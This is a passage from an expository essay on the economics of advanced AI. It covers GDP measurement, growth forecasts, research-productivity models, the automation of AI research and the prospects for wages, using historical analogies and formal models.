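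Subtracting all the imports goes too far, however, because part of their price pays for American work. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an invented example. Nvidia pays a manufacturer in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign firm, which builds it into a server. An American datacentre buys the server for $50,000. Statisticians add the $50,000 as investment and subtract it as an import. They should also add a $30,000 export for Nvidia's design, but customs records miss it because the chip did not leave the United States, and the foreign firm does not pay separately for the design. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave this value out of their figures, so it is missing from world output as well.

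Epoch AI estimates that this has made American growth look about 0.3 percentage points a year too low. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent pace, the gap would reach almost two points by the end of 2028. The missing income appears in gross domestic income, an alternative measure that adds up wages, profits and taxes, but that measure has its own errors. The correction is large compared with official growth of 1.5% in the latest quarter available to Epoch AI. But it measures what America earns from designing chips, and Nvidia would earn the same if its customers left the chips idle, so it isn't evidence that AI workers are adding much to output.

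There is some direct evidence that AI is replacing labour. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in which one in five said that AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. The survey did not measure how much work that was.

Forecasts still cover an enormous range, mostly because forecasters assume different kinds of AI:

| Forecast | What AI does | Effect |
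|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Cuts costs on about 5% of tasks | Under 0.1 points a year for ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Gradually spreads through exposed jobs | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Cuts costs more, on more tasks | 0.7 points a year for ten years |
| Inference Magazine | Agents take over much cognitive work | 3 to 9 points a year in the near future |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continues past automation | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
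| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Makes all machines improve like computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Does nearly all work | Even odds of 30% a year this century |

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Total growth over the next few years can test the faster forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth is already above 4% at the start of the simulation, so American growth still near 2% in 2030 would be strong evidence against that case, but much weaker evidence against a later explosion in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI took over the same share of tasks each year, output would grow slowly at first and very quickly at the end, because the last tasks hold back the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

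AI's share of national income would be better evidence about the elasticity. The share should keep growing if AI easily replaces other inputs, and peak and then shrink if AI mostly depends on scarce inputs. AI companies' revenue more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, which is consistent with easy replacement so far, but computing's share of income also rose in the late 1990s before its long decline.

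Nordhaus's tests need repeating too. Labour's share of output in American non-farm business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else. In his simulation, growth became extreme when capital's share passed about 80%. At the trend he measured, a rise of just under half a point a year, reaching 80% would take another 70 years. A rise of several points within a few years would be a strong sign that the past trend had broken, although a few very profitable companies could cause such a rise without much automation.

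Prices and productivity in physical work would show whether the bottleneck is easing. If physical work is the bottleneck, repairs, building and nursing should get more expensive relative to software, and people should spend a larger share of their income on them. If output per hour in construction started to rise by 5 or 10% a year, as robots or factory-made buildings spread, the main reason to expect AI-driven growth to fade would be much weaker.

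No statistic available soon can show whether AI will eventually do every task or leave the last few per cent to people. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth is almost identical in both futures for 75 years. It then explodes if AI does every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep the last few per cent.

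## How much discovery more AI researchers would add

Amodei calls his AI workers geniuses because he expects them to discover things. A discovery raises output differently from an extra hour of work because ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of spreadsheet code. Once somebody has written it, a million people can use it at the same time, whereas giving a million people a computer takes a million computers. The average person's income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per head, so a larger population that finds more ideas can make everyone richer.

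### Population and invention

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled population growth over most of human history. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. He also assumed that, until recently, better techniques increased the population rather than people's incomes. Together, these assumptions imply that a larger population grows at a faster rate.

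Until the 1960s, world population generally grew faster as it got larger. It grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, when there were at most a few million people. It grew by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s, when there were more than three billion people. The rate then fell, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

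Two quantities that both rise for thousands of years will match fairly well whatever the cause, so Kremer looked for a better test. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people make more inventions, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus sailed. Kremer adjusted his model to match the Old World and calculated what it implied for the others:

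| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no influence on technology, the chance that all five places would rank in the same order by technology as by size would be 1 in 120.

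Five cases are very few, and the Old World had other advantages, such as more domesticable animals. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. Kremer's data are good evidence that more minds produce more ideas, but a poor guide to how many more. They also concern everyone who can share ideas, not single countries. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, and the neighbours of a country of geniuses would benefit in the same way if its owner shared the ideas.

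### The idea-production equation

Charles Jones's model describes how many ideas a given number of researchers will find:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- ***A*** is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity that they make possible. Its growth rate is the percentage by which productivity rises each year.
- ***R*** is research effort, for example the number of researchers at work.
- **λ** (lambda) measures duplication. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they go only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them do the same work.
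- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing at the same rate for ever. If it is above zero, each gain makes the next one harder.

For growth to stay constant when β is above zero, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. Long-run growth is therefore λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. The number of researchers has to keep growing for the economy to keep growing, because a one-off increase speeds up progress only for a time, though it leaves productivity higher.

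*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured β by comparing progress with research effort, defined as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth fell by a little under half, so progress per researcher dropped by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

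Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to about 3.4 for the whole economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. If λ is 1 and β is 3, using AI to multiply the number of researchers by a thousand would eventually make productivity ten times as high as it would otherwise have been. With the same λ and chips' β of 0.2, doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise chip density 32-fold. The whole-economy estimate is less reliable than the one for chips, because its measure of research includes spending on films and music, and productivity growth has causes other than new ideas. But Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in nearly every case they examined.

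Rich countries may need AI researchers just to keep their growth from slowing. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people doing research and better matching of people to jobs, none of which can increase indefinitely.

### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI lets biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most of the progress in biology. A few researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. People could also have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a general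 editing tool. A larger number of talented researchers might have done so earlier.

He limits himself to a tenfold speed-up because he thinks five things hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
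- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and greater intelligence extends the forecast only a little.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow the use of good ideas.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He treats only physical law as an absolute limit. AI might get around the other limits over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces animal trials.

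MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the wider argument that advanced AI is likely to compress a century of change across all technology into ten years. If the century from 1925 had passed at that speed, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. World research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the thinking done by people. Once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort will therefore grow at close to AI's rate.

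Jones's equation can test the arithmetic. Suppose that human research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year. If λ is 1, the next hundred years would then contain about 1,290 times as much research as this year. Fitting the same progress into ten years takes about 130 times today's research effort in each of them. β drops out of the calculation, because it makes ideas harder to find by the same amount on either path. Growth 500 times as fast as 4% is roughly 20-fold a year, so AI would reach the required effort soon after matching human researchers, even if duplication were severe:

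| λ | Research effort needed for ten years, compared with today | Time for AI to get there after matching human research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 times | 1.6 years |
| 0.75 | 245 times | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 990 times | 2.3 years |
| 0.25 | 85,000 times | 3.8 years |

On these assumptions, a century of discovery in a decade looks almost modest. AI's growth trend would have to last only a few years beyond parity, and estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run make such numbers plausible. The calculation's weak points are that it treats all research as thinking and assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are.

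Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, attacks the idea that research is all thinking, with a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job goes *S* times as fast, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole only 65% faster. To go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, including any experiments and approvals in that share. This limit applies to a single project. If a drug takes ten years to test, more researchers cannot shorten that, but they might find a hundred drugs to test at once, which would give patients a hundred new medicines after ten years instead of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields like drug development and particle physics than in mathematics or computer science.

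### A million researchers at once

A million people working for a year do as many hours of research as one person working for a million years, but they would not make the same discoveries. The lone researcher could build on every result before choosing the next question, while the million would have to choose most of theirs without knowing what the others had found.

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that growth models have mostly ignored these constraints. He points out that a constant λ allows for some duplication but still implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install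 them, test them and then start again.

He therefore adds a limit to the model, which he calls parallelisation technology: whatever lets people or agents divide up research, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory's production line is an example, because engineers can use it to test many changes at once. At any moment, the scarcer of research effort and parallelisation technology determines how fast the field moves. What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how quickly the technology for dividing up the work improves:

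- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models hold and progress keeps accelerating.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress moves to a higher rate and stays there.

Some of the work in AI research has to happen in order. Some computations in a training run, for example, need the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes fifty two-week experiments, each depending on the last, it will take nearly two years whether ten agents or ten million work on it. Generations of AI might face a similar limit. If successive generations took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number can, however much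 better each one is than the last.

Experiments also need chips. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the work would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The magazine argued in early 2025 that leading companies were short of computing power, not researchers. Chips that run AI researchers can't be used for experiments, so it concluded that a company should run no copies unless their ideas were better than those of its best staff. This is too strong, because a million copies take up only 6% of the leading company's chips in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, and even agents with ordinary ideas could save more than that by finding errors before expensive experiments start. But the competition for chips does help explain why the millionth copy would be worth much less than the first.

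### Why the limits might give way

Trammell lists several ways AI could speed up research besides running more copies. AI researchers may develop better *research taste*, the ability to predict which experiments are worth running, which helps most when experiments are scarce. They would also be easier to coordinate than people because they share the same training, so the number that can usefully work together might jump when AI replaces human researchers. Trammell expects this jump to happen once, after which the number would again be limited, at a higher level. Shared errors would still be a problem, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

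Amodei allows for the limit in his forecast. He expects a fixed delay, because scientists have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce, but he thinks a great deal of other work could go on in parallel. This fits a tenfold speed-up much better than a thousandfold one.

The most optimistic reply is that AI researchers improve the AI that does the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, on past evidence, this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Jones's equation to state the condition for acceleration. If a 1% better technology raises research capacity by *e*%, progress accelerates when λ × *e* is greater than β and slows down when it is less. In this model,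 *e* eventually settles at the lower of two values, one set by how quickly better software gets more work out of existing chips and the other by how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. So if people keep a fixed share of the research, progress cannot keep accelerating, much as weak links limit ordinary production.

Trammell accepts that an explosion is possible only if AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it. He adds that checking this is no longer enough, because we also need to measure how well research can be divided up, which hardly anyone has tried to do. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

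### Fields without laboratories

The economist Benjamin Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on how many of the research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. Mathematics is well suited to AI on all three counts. A mathematician needs no equipment, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can confirm a finished proof. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* describes mathematics as one of the easiest fields to put into explicit rules, and notes that individuals working with AI now produce research-quality results.

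AI made very fast progress in mathematics in 2026. In May an AI produced a proof about unit distances, a problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. That summer OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems. Yet at the end of July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still said that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory would be a significant step forward.

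In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The limits that Epoch AI described in July had lasted about three months. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

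These results are strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, and that many copies working at once can do so even on hard problems. They are much weaker evidence about economic growth, because a theorem adds to *A* in Jones's equation only when somebody uses it to make something better or cheaper, and most theorems have no such use for a long time.

Progress in biology has been much less even. By 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had determined about 190,000 in half a century. AlphaFold needed those laboratory results to learn from, and most of biology has no comparable collection. The number of new medicines has not risen in the same way. The US regulator approved 53 new drugs in 2020 and 50 in 2024. It is too early to draw a firm conclusion from those figures, since a drug takes about ten years to develop,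 but that delay is itself the bottleneck. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for a fatal lung disease in about 18 months. Tests on people began in 2021, and the results of a 71-patient trial appeared only in 2025.

### AI research by AI

Experiments slow AI research more than mathematics but less than biology. AI experiments run on computers, so nobody waits for cells to grow, but they take time and a lot of chips. AI is also the field where faster research could speed up further research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, notes that some experts take the growing use of AI at the leading companies as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of software tools.

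By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic put into use, according to an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark cited in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Anthropic's estimate for research as a whole, which also involves deciding what to try, is much lower. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

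The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work under supervision is not the same as doing it alone. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share's increase within six months is more striking than its level. If it reached 90%, research could go up to ten times as fast by the same formula, though the remaining 10% would probably include the slowest experiments.

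There is also some evidence that AI progress has sped up. A model's *pretraining loss* is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from data OpenAI published in November 2026 that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. One would expect this if AI had begun to speed up AI research. But a new method or a large increase in computing power at a single company could produce the same acceleration, and the loss measures how well models predict OpenAI's own code, not how well they do useful work.

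Agents have also begun to improve the software around them. In July 2026 the company Weco announced what it called the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement, after its agent had spent eight days without supervision rebuilding its own research harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Rebuilding a harness takes much less computing power than training a new model, so the agent could repeat the process many times without running into the chip shortage that would slow self-improvement through training new models.

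*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether recursive improvement is possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats such an explosion as a serious enough possibility to study. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

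## Wages and ownership when cognitive labour is abundant

New ideas can raise a country's average income without raising anyone's wages. Most people live mainly on their wages, so what happens to them depends on what work employers would still pay people to do and who owns the AI that does the rest. Economists have compared today's workers with horses, which lost nearly all their work in the age of the tractor; with city residents, most of whom lose little or nothing when many immigrants arrive; and with labourers in early industrial Britain, who waited about sixty years for their share of the gains.

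### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison with horses famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as farm horses did before tractors replaced them entirely. He expected computers to have a greater effect than earlier machines because they do mental work. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a 1982 article in which he wrote that computers were already taking on white-collar jobs, starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones.

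American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Cars and trucks replaced horses much faster off the farm, where the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925.

Inventions before the petrol engine took some jobs from horses and created others. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from 29 to one in three years, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine could do almost everything a horse did, but replacing horses still took decades. In 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. A farmer that year could easily have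 concluded that tractors and horses worked best together. High employment today is therefore weak evidence about what happens once machines can do nearly every job.

People differ from horses in several ways that matter when machines replace their labour. They can change occupation, so farm workers displaced by tractors could move to factories and offices, but this helps only while there are jobs that machines do badly. People can also own assets, which horses cannot. The United States used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, and the farmers who owned the land gained from the change. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding animals that cost more to keep than they earned, whereas nobody sets the size of the human population to suit employers.

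Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He pointed out that the working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose, so workers took part of the benefit of machinery as leisure. The week then stopped shrinking, and he wanted governments to shorten it again and to support family incomes. His fears about unemployment have not come true so far, since the American rate has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak of over 10%. The horse comparison is a fair warning about what labour could be worth, but we can't infer from it how well people would live.

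### Immigrants

Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of AIs to immigrants suggests a milder outcome, because economists have mostly found that immigration has little effect on wages. The best-known case is the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when about 125,000 Cubans reached the United States in a few months and Miami's labour force grew by about 7%. David Card compared Miami with similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of other low-skilled workers. George Borjas later looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30%, but his critics replied that the sample was tiny and that the mix of people in it had changed. A 2016 review by the US National Academies concluded that immigration had very little effect on overall wages over ten years or more, and that any losses were mostly among earlier immigrants and people without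 a high-school diploma.

The Cobb–Douglas formula shows why immigration should have a small effect on wages. If labour grows by 7% and capital stays the same, wages fall by 2.7%. Investors then build more workplaces for the newcomers, and wages recover. Immigrants also rent flats and buy food, and many of them do different jobs from the people already there.

If AI agents double the effective workforce and can do any job, while capital stays fixed, wages fall by 24% and the owners of capital earn 52% more. Human workers and capital owners together have 6% more income than before, but the workers' share of it is smaller, and the agents' earnings go to whoever owns the agents. Normally, new investment would reverse the fall in wages. But investors who find labour profitable can buy more AI workers as easily as more machinery for people to use, so the supply of labour can keep growing, whereas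 the Miami boatlift was a one-time increase.

A smaller migration may be a closer comparison for a country of geniuses. After the Soviet Union collapsed, hundreds of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians in the fields where Soviet research had been strongest then published less, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. University posts and journal pages were limited. When demand for the work doesn't grow, very able newcomers can do a lot of harm to the people whose work is most like theirs, even if the field as a whole learns from them.

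### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that he was largely right about the decades before he wrote. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. In the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Growth was uneven within each period, as these figures in per cent a year show:

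| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. In Allen's explanation, the new machinery raised the demand for capital, and the return on capital rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Factory owners saved and invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with output.

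Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Gregory Clark thinks there was no pause, because he estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing.

If Allen is right, the pause ended because owners reinvested their profits and the factories they built needed workers. AI companies and their suppliers are investing too, but while mill owners who bought more looms had to hire more weavers, datacentre owners can add chips and hire hardly anyone. Unless production still needs people, the British case doesn't support the hope that wages will eventually catch up. Even if they do, the wait can be long. Someone who started work in Britain in 1800 could have worked for thirty years without a rise in real pay. If AI's transformation ran at ten times the speed, as Demis Hassabis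 expects, a sixty-year pause would last six years.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists think people will always have paid work, even if AI becomes better than them at everything. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least other work.

Suppose that in an hour a person can write two business letters or fix one software fault, while an agent can write ten letters or fix twenty faults. The agent is better at both, but the person has a comparative advantage in letters, because in the time each takes to write one letter, the agent could fix two faults and the person only half of one. If the person writes letters for an hour, the agent saves 12 minutes, enough to fix four faults. The person's hour is therefore worth four fixes to an employer, although the person could have made only one.

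The same 12 minutes also set a ceiling on the person's pay, because no employer will pay someone more than it costs to have an agent do the work:

| Price of an agent-hour | Highest wage for an hour of letters |
|---|---|
| $200 | $40 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects, comparative advantage does not predict the level of wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

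A wage of $1 an hour is less terrible than it sounds if other prices fall too. With agent-hours at $5, a letter costs 50 cents and a fix 25 cents, so an hour's pay still buys two letters or four fixes. But AI doesn't make some things cheaper, such as land, and if rent and food still cost $20 a day, nobody could live on this wage.

Noah Smith makes the optimistic case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He imagines that the computing needed for an hour's medical appointment could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor's hour is worth only $200, but the patient should still see the human, because using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. Smith says only that good jobs are possible, and only if something limits AI without also limiting people. His main candidate is computing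 power, since human brains don't use chips. To readers who expect chips to become very cheap, he replies that people in a richer world would want more AI and so bid up its price.

That reply is only partly convincing. The price of computing depends on the least valuable use it is put to, and owners with more chips put them to less valuable uses. In Smith's example, once another AI engineer would add less than $1,000, the AI would start seeing patients. He also cites the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, but each new generation of factories has also produced far more computing power. Demand has grown quickly enough to keep AI companies' revenue rising, as Smith would expect, but the price of a given level of performance has kept falling.

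A comparative advantage does not guarantee that a worker earns enough to cover their upkeep. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if the extra hauling earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer sells the horse. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) thinks that human pay could likewise fall below what a person needs to live.

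Smith accepts this possibility. He notes that horses lost out partly because they competed with other uses for urban land and human time, and that people would compete with AI for energy. He therefore favours laws to keep datacentres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

### What two models predict

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask how much computing a machine needs for each small task that makes up human work. Machines can do any task below a certain threshold, which rises every year. If some tasks are always too complex, people may never run out of work. If every task has a finite complexity, machines eventually do them all. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions:

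| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a slow remainder | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

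Wages collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until one more worker adds no more output than one more machine would. With the values Korinek and Suh use, the hourly wage falls by nearly two thirds while output grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investors build so much equipment that labour becomes scarce again, much as it did at the end of Engels' pause.

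Korinek and Suh then changed some of the assumptions. When a tenth of income goes to something whose supply is fixed, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even after machines could do all the work. Slower automation may also help workers a good deal, but it reduces output by a growing percentage.

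Restrepo (2025) assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI can do any valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as live performance, which doesn't. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. He argues that a country of geniuses would not leave some bottlenecks to people and specialise in the rest, because the human part would stay the same size and hold back everything else.

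In Restrepo's end state, a person earns at most the value of the computing that it would take to replace them, as in the table of letters. Pay then stops rising with output, because each extra chip adds to output without making human work more useful. Labour's share of income tends to zero even though wages never do. His formula gives a ceiling for that share:

human computing / (human computing + AI computing)

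Restrepo assumes that a brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, so the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do between 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^27. All AI chips in 2025 could together do about 10^22. If that total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human workforce between 2034 and 2038, and the ceiling on labour's share of income would fall to 50%. About five years later the ceiling would be 1%. These dates assume that AI can do all work by then, including physical work. They would be earlier if software did a person's job with fewer operations than a brain uses.

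Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before, so nobody would accept less for working outside it. The results differ because Restrepo's economy starts with labour alone, while Korinek and Suh's workers need equipment. In Korinek and Suh's simulation the return on capital roughly triples, so people in the zone would have to pay about three times as much for equipment, which would leave them with the same low wage as everyone else. Restrepo says that his proof fails if the economy needs other scarce resources, although the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. So workers' position depends heavily on whether they own the equipment and land they use.

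Other economists have questioned Restrepo's assumption that machines can take over every bottleneck at reasonable cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that machines need enormous amounts of computing to walk and handle objects. If automating physical tasks is expensive enough, people will keep doing them for a long time, and labour will keep a positive share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is checking. People would still have to decide what they want done, verify the result and accept liability for it, so their work would still have value. The first objection seems stronger, because better robots may take decades to build, while AI systems are already learning to check some kinds of work.

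### Young workers and office jobs in 2026

In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reported. Even in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cognitive workers' wages in 2030 are only 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and GDP is 32% higher. Other wages grow faster, and people move out of cognitive jobs.

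White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report calculates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, because firms hired fewer people, not because of layoffs. It names AI as a possible cause, but the size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued, and firms might have slowed their office hiring anyway.

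In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement" because the gap mainly affects people starting out. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published in October, reported a similar pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not visibly fallen. A fall in hiring of young people can have little effect on headcount because they are a small share of staff. If young recruits make up 2% of a firm's staff each year and it hires a tenth fewer of them, its headcount is only 0.2% lower as a result.

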